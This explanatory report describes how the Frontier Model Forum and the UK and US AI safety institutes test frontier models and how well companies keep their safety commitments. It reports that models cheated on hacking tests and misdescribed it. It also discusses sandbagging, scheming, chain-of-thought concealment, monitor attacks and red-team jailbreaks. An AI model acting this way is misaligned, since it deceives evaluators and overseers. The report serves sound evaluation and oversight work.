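# The Frontier Model Forum and government AI safety institutes: how they test models, and how well companies have kept their commitments

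## What are the Frontier Model Forum and the AI safety institutes?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body in which six large AI developers work out common ways to test and secure their most capable models. AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test such models. The developers set up the Forum in July 2023. Britain and the United States announced institutes that autumn and have since renamed them. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

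An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. Its abilities come from training rather than being programmed individually, so the developer learns what it can do largely by running evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. Most of these abilities are useful or harmless, but people worry about the others, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a water company's computers. Another concern is that the company selling the model usually does most of the testing.

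### The Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google posted as *Frontier Model Forum*, they wrote that governments and industry already agreed on the need for guardrails, and that safety standards and evaluations needed more work. They listed four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and academics, and support for using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

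The Frontier Model Forum has since dropped the last of those from its list. It now gives itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It concentrates on large risks to public safety, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. None of the mandates calls for the Forum to test models itself.

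The founders first defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this excludes every model already on the market. For membership purposes, the Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or in tests of high-risk abilities. A developer some months behind the leader can therefore qualify. The Forum says it chose the broader wording to bring in more developers.

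Few companies have joined the Frontier Model Forum. It announced Amazon and Meta as new members in May 2024 and has added none since. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June, lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its author, Chris Meserole, is the Forum's executive director and answers to a board of representatives from those firms. Applicants must show a record of safety work, among other things, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

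Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, and programmes took somewhat more than half of spending in each year. That is enough to cover working groups, reports and a modest staff, but not a laboratory able to test every new frontier model.

The larger sum is in the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing and the Forum took over. Some of the money has paid for tests that outsiders can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the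 Virology Capabilities Test with a grant from the fund and has made it available to regulators and academics as well as to companies' safety teams. Even when such tests are good, they depend partly on money from the developers whose products they check.

Information-sharing took longest to arrange. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities (a new way round a model's safeguards, for example), threats (who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how), and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The first use of the channel to make headlines was against adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers without permission. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described how the three companies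 were using the Forum to detect it. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. There is a safety argument for this work, since the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. The companies also have money at stake, as US officials estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the estimate.

The Forum has drawn suspicion since its first week because it is an industry body that helps write the standards for its members' products. Confino (2023), reporting on the launch for Fortune, quoted a commentator named Fagan, who said policymakers, not the companies or their non-profit, should be responsible for preventing undue influence. The Forum's policy is not to lobby, though its American tax status, 501(c)(6), is the usual one for trade associations and permits lobbying. In practice, its testimony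 to Congress came close to lobbying. Meserole, representing the developers, said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, but then gave policy advice that was mild by Washington's standards. He advised policymakers to build on existing channels between companies and government "rather than creating entirely new channels", and said that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share.

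### The institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had created earlier in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the institute on 26 October, Donelan (2023) told the House of Lords in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. It opened on 2 November, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that the United States announced its own institute during the summit. In the UK government's press release for the opening, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Several other governments have since founded institutes.

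The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave several reasons for the state to test AI models that companies already test themselves. Developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only governments hold. The document gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and sharing information between companies, governments and the public. The government also promised the institute priority access to a £300 million network of research supercomputers.

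According to the same document, the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Ministers had said in the press release that they wanted to stop AI developers "marking their own homework". But the institute can test a model only if the developer gives it access, and the developer decides how to respond to the results.

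Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the change to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* included his assurance that the institute's work "won't change" and a statement that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those two statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's founding document, which made societal harms, including biased outputs and discrimination, one of four priorities for early evaluations. The institute kept the other three, which were help for malicious actors, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over a system. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained that other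 programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He added that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. That goes further than the official papers. According to Kyle, the laboratory helps to assess what models can do in science with both civil and military uses, which is testing, not deployment. The February press release also said that another government unit had signed a partnership with Anthropic the same day to explore AI in public services, which makes the British state a prospective customer of a company whose models it tests.

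The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. In 2023 Raimondo had spoken of safety standards and "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. By May 2026 the emphasis was on national security, service to industry and rivalry with other countries. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing and best practice, and listed a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the agreements' aims.

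Testing continued regardless. NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that day, and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The new agreements build on earlier ones, which the two sides had renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities. The renamings narrowed the subject in Britain and changed the stated purpose in America, but both governments kept their access to models before release. The Forum has also turned to CBRN and cyber risks, so all three bodies now focus on much the same short list of dangers.

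### From a test result to a release decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a new model and wants to sell it. The developer has already published a safety framework, a policy that links test results to decisions on training, safeguards and release. The framework includes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. If the model can give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before release. In a brief, the Forum describes a core threshold of this kind as the point where a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

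The developer begins pre-deployment testing, which means testing the model before its public release. It might start with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, on what to do when a virus experiment goes wrong. The hard part is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and tuning to bring out the model's full ability. Weak elicitation produces a low score that makes the model seem safer than it is. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will score badly however much it knows, so testers, including CAISI, often use a version whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed.

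The model scores high, but answering questions correctly doesn't show that it can help someone do laboratory work, so the developer runs an uplift study. One group of volunteers attempts a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help, and another group attempts it without. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. The developer may also ask an outside body, such as UK AISI, for a third-party assessment, which involves testing the model or reviewing the company's safety claims.

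Suppose all of this evidence agrees, and the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. Its framework now requires it to train the model to refuse such requests, monitor conversations for misuse, and protect the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The company tests these safeguards and is supposed to delay the release until they work. When it releases the model, it also publishes a system card, a document that reports the safety tests.

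In this example, the company set the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and made the decision. It invited an outsider to take part at one point. A low score would not have proved that the model lacked the ability being tested, because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The British government acknowledged in its AI safety institute's founding document that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to confirm that safeguards work.

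### Testing methods, safety frameworks and pledges

News reports often confuse testing methods, safety frameworks and collective pledges. A testing method, such as the virology questions or the uplift study, is a procedure for finding something out, and it is bad if it measures the wrong thing or measures it poorly. A safety framework is a single company's commitment to act on what the tests find. It can fail even when the tests are excellent, for instance if the threshold is too high or the company rewrites the framework. A collective pledge is a promise that several companies make together, usually to a government, and it often commits them to having a framework or allowing testing. A company can fully keep such a pledge by publishing a weak framework, and it can test well without having signed any pledge.

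The main collective pledges, in order of date:

- **July 2023, White House voluntary commitments.** Seven companies, including the Forum's four founders, promised the US government to test their models before release, partly with outside experts.
- **November 2023, Bletchley testing agreement.** Leading developers and 11 countries agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, as the UK AI Safety Institute recorded in its fourth progress report.
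- **May 2024, Frontier AI Safety Commitments.** At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control, according to Data Center Knowledge (2024).
- **March 2025, Forum information-sharing agreement.** The Forum's members agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.
- **July 2025, EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.** The European Commission published a code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
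- **September 2026, White House accord.** Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, with first deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

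## How does the Frontier Model Forum say models should be tested?

The Forum's members first test a new model for dangerous abilities. If they find any, they check whether their safeguards keep people from using those abilities. The Forum's main guide to finding dangerous abilities is *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), the first in a series of reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. It deals mainly with CBRN weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and models that can do AI research on their own.

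The Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in how much they can prove. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's scores with an older model's. A bottleneck assessment tests for the particular abilities that would-be attackers lack. A threat simulation assessment has people or the model act out a large part of an attack. Before running any of them, the developer has to identify the risks it is worried about.

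### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out who might use a model to cause severe harm, and how. The developer picks a broad danger, such as biological weapons, and writes detailed scenarios with the help of specialists. The specialists draw on past cases and on what they expect the next models to be able to do. The developer then uses the scenarios to decide which tests to run.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) goes into more detail for hacking. A developer might start from the worst attacks on record, such as the NotPetya malware attack, and set out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. The developer states its assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources, then looks for the steps where attackers tend to get stuck, because a model's help would matter most there. All the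 later tests depend on this work, so if the scenarios leave out a type of attacker or a route to harm, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

### Relative capability assessments

The easiest way to clear a new model is to show that it is no more capable than one the developer has already judged safe. The developer runs both models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum mentions LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests knowledge an attacker might use. It also recommends general science and reasoning tests, which sometimes detect a jump in ability that specialised tests miss.

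If the new model scores consistently lower than a model that was safe without safeguards, the developer can conclude that the new one is safe enough too. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough, provided the developer applies them in a similar way. Both conclusions rely on the assessment of the earlier model, so any mistake in that assessment carries over to the new one.

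The comparison is only fair if testers prompt both models in the same way and at a similar stage of development. They also need to check that the test questions weren't in the training data, and repeat the questions in different words. Testers need to explain a low score, because the model may lack the ability, refuse to answer, or be "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly). The benchmark also has to be hard enough to separate the models, because it no longer measures improvement when the best ones all score close to 100%.

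Even a fair comparison provides little evidence about real attacks. Cyber benchmarks often use "capture the flag" exercises, hacking puzzles with a hidden target, which reproduce only part of what an attacker does. Biology benchmarks do not account for how hard it is to get dangerous materials. The Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and that different companies run and score the same benchmark differently. A new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may not show up in the scores. In that case, the Forum wants subject experts to judge whether the ability would help an attacker.

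Whether a developer should do closer testing depends mostly on how near the model is to a capability threshold. If the model is far below the threshold, a modest gain over the older model is acceptable, because the new model would still be below it even if the measurement were far off. If it is near the threshold, a small gain may matter, and the developer should test more closely. Many developers also set in advance an amount of improvement, or a length of time, that triggers closer testing regardless. The Forum would rather developers test too many models than too few, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

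### Bottleneck assessments

If experts believe that novices who try to make a biological weapon usually fail at the lab work, a bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can get a novice through it. If it can't, the obstacle remains, and the developer can argue that the model would add little risk even if it were widely available with no safeguards. The evidence comes from benchmarks, red-teaming (in which experts play the attacker) and sometimes trials with volunteers.

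Testers need to decide what level of capability is too high. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum suggests using a human expert as the benchmark, such as someone with a PhD in virology. If a novice using the model does far worse than the expert on the key tasks, that counts as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert level. That may well be true of engineering a new virus, but it is less obvious for cruder weapons, with which someone merely competent could do a lot of damage.

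Good elicitation matters more here than in a comparison of two models. Even attackers with few resources can overcome refusal training with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) or a little extra training. The Forum therefore recommends testing a version of the model that seldom refuses, possibly with additional training in the dangerous subject. The Forum called these tests "maximal capability evaluations" in an earlier brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It also warned against assuming an attacker with unlimited resources, which would make almost any model look dangerous.

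A finding that a model is safe can become outdated, because users often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. The Forum therefore advises developers to leave a safety margin or set a date for retesting. The experts may also have chosen the wrong bottleneck to test. In the Forum's example, a model that is bad at inventing new biological threats could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker can also combine models, using one for ideas and another for the practical details, even if neither would show a dangerous capability when tested alone. A developer can do little about this because it doesn't control its competitors' models.

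### Threat simulation assessments

If the model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer can simulate the threat. For a biological weapon, this might mean an uplift study covering the main laboratory steps, with novices as volunteers. For cyberattacks, testers might put the model in an isolated software environment and see whether it can find a new vulnerability and build a complete attack without human guidance.

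With this kind of study, nobody has to guess which step is the bottleneck. If the volunteers with the model do little or no better, the developer has grounds to call the risk low, even if the model did well on narrower tests. If they do much better, the difference helps the developer estimate the risk and check whether the proposed safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum recommends control groups, random assignment, enough participants and repeated trials to make such a study reliable.

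Getting enough participants is difficult, as a February 2026 randomised trial by Hong and colleagues shows. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. On its face, this suggests that the models made no difference or even hindered the novices.

But if the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages mean that four people finished with AI and five without it. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. With so few finishers, a standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with models making novices much less likely to succeed, having no effect, or nearly tripling their success rate.

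The trial would probably have missed even a large effect. If the models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the expected result would have been about ten finishers against five, and a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

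In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues also estimated the uplift at 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is evidently based on more than the completion rates, whose ratio is about 0.8. It suggests some benefit from the models, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Unplanned analyses also deserve less weight, because researchers can choose among many of them once they have seen the data.

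The trial still shows that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since about 19 in 20 of the novices with AI failed to finish. But the models dated from mid-2025. A developer couldn't use the result to clear a more capable model released since then, because an argument from relative capability works only for models no more capable than the one already tested.

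The Forum had warned in its 2025 report that a negative result may reflect the experiment's design, including "statistical noise", rather than a real limit of the model. Simulations can also exaggerate the danger, because the organisers give volunteers a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. Simulations are so expensive that the Forum thinks it may be best to run them periodically, to gauge the risk from AI in general, rather than for each new model.

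Turning the result into an estimate of risk is harder still. One approach the Forum describes combines the uplift with the number of potential attackers, the likelihood that they would try, and their chance of success in the real world. If these factors multiply, an uplift somewhere between 0.74 and 2.62 means the risk could be anywhere from about a quarter lower than without the model to more than two and a half times as high, even before accounting for uncertainty about the number of attackers. The Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed method for this step.

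### When to test, and who should do it

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers start with comparison, then test bottlenecks, then run simulations, but it expects them to run some assessments in parallel or repeat them. A comparison takes days. Bottleneck tests on a model near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if developers find something worrying.

The right time to test depends on the danger. People with few resources can misuse a model on a large scale only once it is widely available, so developers can test for that close to release. Other dangers arise earlier, since a model might take unexpected actions inside the company or deceive its testers, and a sophisticated attacker might steal it before training ends. The Forum advises paying attention to the abilities behind these dangers during training, though it admits that unfinished models are hard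 to assess. Until the model is finished, developers can watch simple benchmark scores for sudden jumps. A surprisingly low score may also need investigating, since the test could be faulty or the model could be underperforming on purpose.

If early signs suggest minimal risk, the Forum accepts limited deployments outside the company while testing continues, for instance to red-teamers and trusted partners. Some developers may also install safeguards strong enough for any result they might get, and complete the detailed tests during a limited release. This saves time and is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the company is relying on them before it knows how dangerous the model is.

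According to the Forum, most frontier developers keep the people who assess a model separate from those who build it, and some add internal reviewers who challenge the methods. The Forum also describes separating the testers from the executives who decide on release. This gives the testers some protection from commercial pressure and makes a named person responsible for accepting any remaining risk. However, the testers, reviewers and executives all work for a company that makes money by releasing models.

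The Forum is lukewarm about preregistration, in which testers write down their questions, scoring and analysis before they begin. It explains well what this prevents, such as "fishing" for a particular result or changing the criteria afterwards. But it says preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because teams often discover flaws in an experiment only after it has begun. This is a weak objection, since testers can register a plan, change it when they have to, and report what they changed.

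### Testing the safeguards

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to determine whether it can make the model safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) describes how members choose the risks and set the thresholds. According to the Forum, the frameworks typically cover only a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks.

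The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published on 30 June, covers the safeguards themselves. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, use automatic filters called classifiers to catch dangerous requests and answers, or restrict who gets access. Developers combine several of these because none is reliable alone. For example, removing everything dangerous about viruses from the training data would also remove much of what a vaccine researcher needs, and users may be able to restore knowledge a model was trained to forget by retraining it on a small set of examples.

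Testers examine each safeguard separately to find its weaknesses. For a classifier, they measure recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. A company can usually raise recall by making the classifier stricter, but the classifier then blocks more legitimate requests from students and scientists.

Testing the safeguards together is just as important as testing them separately, because good separate results can be misleading. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of such requests get past both. If they miss the same requests, perhaps because the same trick in the wording works on both, 10% get through. The developer can only find out which is the case by testing the whole system. The Forum lists internal teams, outside red-teamers and bounties for reporting flaws as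 ways to run such tests. It notes that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, which makes a failed attack stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

The company must then decide whether the residual risk, the danger left after the safeguards, is acceptable. Some developers have begun to model this risk by combining test results with experts' estimates of how many attackers there might be, how skilled they are and how long they would keep trying. Some also write out their safety claims with the evidence and assumptions behind each one. The Forum's example is Anthropic's report on its safeguards for Claude 4.

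The Forum does not set a limit on residual risk. It says the acceptable level depends on how the company releases the model and on "the broader risk landscape". A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

### Bringing in outsiders

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) described three functions for outside assessors: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

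Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun some tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or examine the argument from the results to the claim of safety. Rerunning tests is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. It can reveal coding errors, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. A review on paper can find bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but it can't show whether a safeguard works as intended.

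For robustness, assessors use their own methods. The Forum's examples are METR, which tests how well models can do research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Assessors may also attack the safeguards directly. This has the best chance of finding a danger that the developer never thought of. The Forum says that employees can do some of this work if they are independent enough of the company's testing team, which may be good practice but isn't third-party assessment in the ordinary sense.

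Supplementation means hiring outside help, such as a biosecurity specialist who designs a test for the developer's staff to use. The Forum acknowledges that its purpose is more to add expertise or capacity than to check safety claims. A company can therefore truthfully say in a system card that it worked with outside experts even if none of them checked its conclusions.

The Forum supports outside assessment with many qualifications. It says outside assessment should complement internal testing but can't replace it, assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and few organisations can yet do the work well and securely. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how in-depth the assessment is. The Forum's list of future work includes methods for sharing assessors' findings without revealing commercial secrets.

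### What the 2026 papers add

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks is its first on applying safety frameworks to one danger. The Forum found that its members' frameworks share two main thresholds. A model needs further scrutiny if it can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack without human help.

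The companies agree only loosely. For instance, Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled" attacker, while one of Meta's concerns automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network. The Forum accepts that nobody has defined "significant" help, so each company uses its own judgement. It also points out that the frameworks generally set no thresholds for help to highly skilled groups, who may be able to do the most harm. It is also unclear how to count a small amount of help to thousands of novices, who together might overwhelm defenders.

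On testing, the report recommends going beyond capture-the-flag puzzles, since testers tell the model exactly what to look for and it may have seen the solutions during training. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, are more realistic but may have no defenders in them. The Forum therefore wants companies to judge a model on many kinds of evidence together. It lists five abilities as strong warning signs:

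- planning an attack
- finding a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about
- writing complex malware
- gaining wider access inside a network
- attacking a well-defended target without help

It doesn't say how many of these would be enough, because in its view the field doesn't yet know what combination of evidence is needed.

Members are far from using a common cyber test. The Forum lists nine public cyber benchmarks that members have cited, but says the list is incomplete. Seven are cited by only one company each, and the other two by three each. One of those two, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well a model fixes ordinary software problems. With so little overlap, it is hard to compare one member's statement that its model is below the cyber threshold with another's.

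Safeguards are also harder to design for hacking than for biological weapons, since defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. An attacker can split a malicious task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, so a filter that checks one request at a time may miss it. The Forum suggests monitoring users' behaviour over time and describes schemes that give vetted defenders access to stronger abilities. It warns that people can forge credentials and that vetting by hand is slow.

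The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page also lists 2026 briefs on monitoring models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), on testing for CBRN and cyber risks in several languages, and on AI agents that use biological tools. In June 2025 the Forum explained that reading a model's chain of thought may expose a bad intention early, but that a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while hiding its aims. In April 2025 the Forum judged that models deliberately failing tests on their own initiative did not yet seem to be a significant risk, but by February 2026 it included models that might hide their abilities among the problems developers had to address.

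### Why there is no standard

The Frontier Model Forum's advice describes what members do or are considering. The Forum says its capability report is "not a description of any single organization's methodology", and it accepts any other method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions. Its third-party report covers "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", which the Forum said did not exist at the time. On safeguards against hacking, the Forum "does not prescribe an ideal combination of techniques". The advice is full of phrases like "developers may" and "some developers", so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

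Yet the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page includes "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among its aims. When the Forum introduced the series, it said it hoped to support the development of standards, and argued that more uniform practice would set clear expectations and let people compare one company's assurances with another's.

There are good reasons to wait. Testing methods are new, and a fixed test may be obsolete within a year because models master it or learn the answers in training. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers needs different safeguards from one that lets anyone download its model. Publishing a detailed protocol for testing weapons skills could also help the wrong people. For this reason, experts review the Forum's cyber papers before publication, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.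 For biology, the Forum has proposed three tiers of test information: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private.

The argument against waiting is that description leaves the hardest decisions to the companies being judged. They choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into elicitation, and can stop when they are satisfied. The Forum acknowledged in the April 2025 report that it gave no detailed guidance on when an ability becomes worrying enough to require more safeguards, although the tests are meant to inform that decision. Outside the Forum, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared company frameworks with risk-management standards and made recommendations for future standards on frontier AI.

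The arguments for flexibility are much stronger for choosing tests than for reporting on them. The Forum could ask every member to state how it elicited the model's abilities, how many people took part in a trial, what result would have changed its decision, and which of the three functions its outside assessors served. This would not stop the science from developing or require a company to publish a dangerous protocol. If a detail was too sensitive to publish, the company could share it with trusted experts instead.

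## How does the UK AI Security Institute test models?

UK AISI runs tests itself, while the Frontier Model Forum advises companies on testing. UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

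When Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he listed three risks for it to study: help with chemical and biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). AISI has since also published studies of how well chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and how much they raise productivity at work. But its most detailed public results are about hacking.

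The institute set out its approach in February 2024, in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. James (2024), in *AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations*, summarised the paper and listed four kinds of test:

- automated capability assessments, in which software puts many questions or tasks to a model and scores the answers
- red-teaming by experts
- human uplift evaluations, the institute's name for uplift studies
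- agent evaluations, in which the model works through a long task alone, using tools such as a command line

Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every model. The others take longer but come closer to what an attacker would do.

DSIT said in a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Yet in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. Both results could be right, since a model might help a beginner complete one procedure but not a whole sequence. But DSIT's claim is too general to show how close a novice is to making a weapon.

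### Inspect

The institute tests models with software called Inspect, which anyone has been able to download and use since spring 2024. A complete test in Inspect is called a "task" and consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

Suppose the institute wants to know whether a model can find flaws in software. Each entry in the dataset contains the instructions for one puzzle and the hidden text that proves the model has solved it. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. A simple solver sends the instructions and takes the first reply. A more elaborate one gives the model a command line and lets it work until it finishes or reaches a set limit. The scorer compares the answer with the hidden text. Essay-style answers have no exact text to match, so the scorer can be a second model with a marking guide.

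Because these parts are separate, testers can change one and keep the others fixed. If a model solves 20% of the puzzles with the simple solver and 50% with the elaborate one, the difference comes from elicitation. Outsiders can also run the same test on another model. Safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But two teams using Inspect can get different scores if they choose different solvers, budgets or marking guides.

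A scorer that checks only the final answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined sometimes cheated in its hacking tests without being prompted to, for instance by searching online for the solution or attacking systems that weren't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gave rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor could have missed cases.

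If testers count runs in which the model cheated as successes, they overestimate the model's abilities. Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't help much, because the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts, which can be extremely long. UK AISI has released two further tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help.

### Testing safeguards

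The institute's red team tests a company's safeguards by trying to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. In the spring of 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four of the team's experts do this with a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. They used a program that sent it thousands of prompts until it answered. The Indian Express, which carried the story, also reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

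One of the institute's main measures of a safeguard is how long experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to DSIT, that time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

This is real progress, but the figure in hours is easy to misread. It applies to specialists with good tools, and an ordinary criminal would probably need longer. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, however, others can use it immediately. Attackers can also automate their attempts, so they can succeed quickly even if most attempts fail. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for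 every 29 attempts.

The red team tells the developer about the flaws it finds, and the developer tries to fix them and reports back. The institute also tests safeguards other than refusals. In July 2026 UK AISI described attacks on the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. In October it found that filtering the training data of biological models was effective, but that further training might undo the effect, a weakness the Forum had also pointed out. The institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards and an example of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

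### What it publishes

Until 2026 the institute published little about individual models. In January 2026 Raconteur counted detailed evaluations of two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute did not name the 22 models in its safeguard tests. It has since published results for several more named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and, jointly with its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3. It typically gives the scores, the number of attempts and the main limitations.

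Other findings are not published. The developer gets the details of a successful attack on its safeguards. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, findings also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts. Keeping a working jailbreak secret is sensible, but withholding the model's name is harder to justify once the company has had time to fix the problem. DSIT acknowledged that protection varies between companies, and customers have good reason to want to know which companies' protections are weaker.

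### "The Last Ones"

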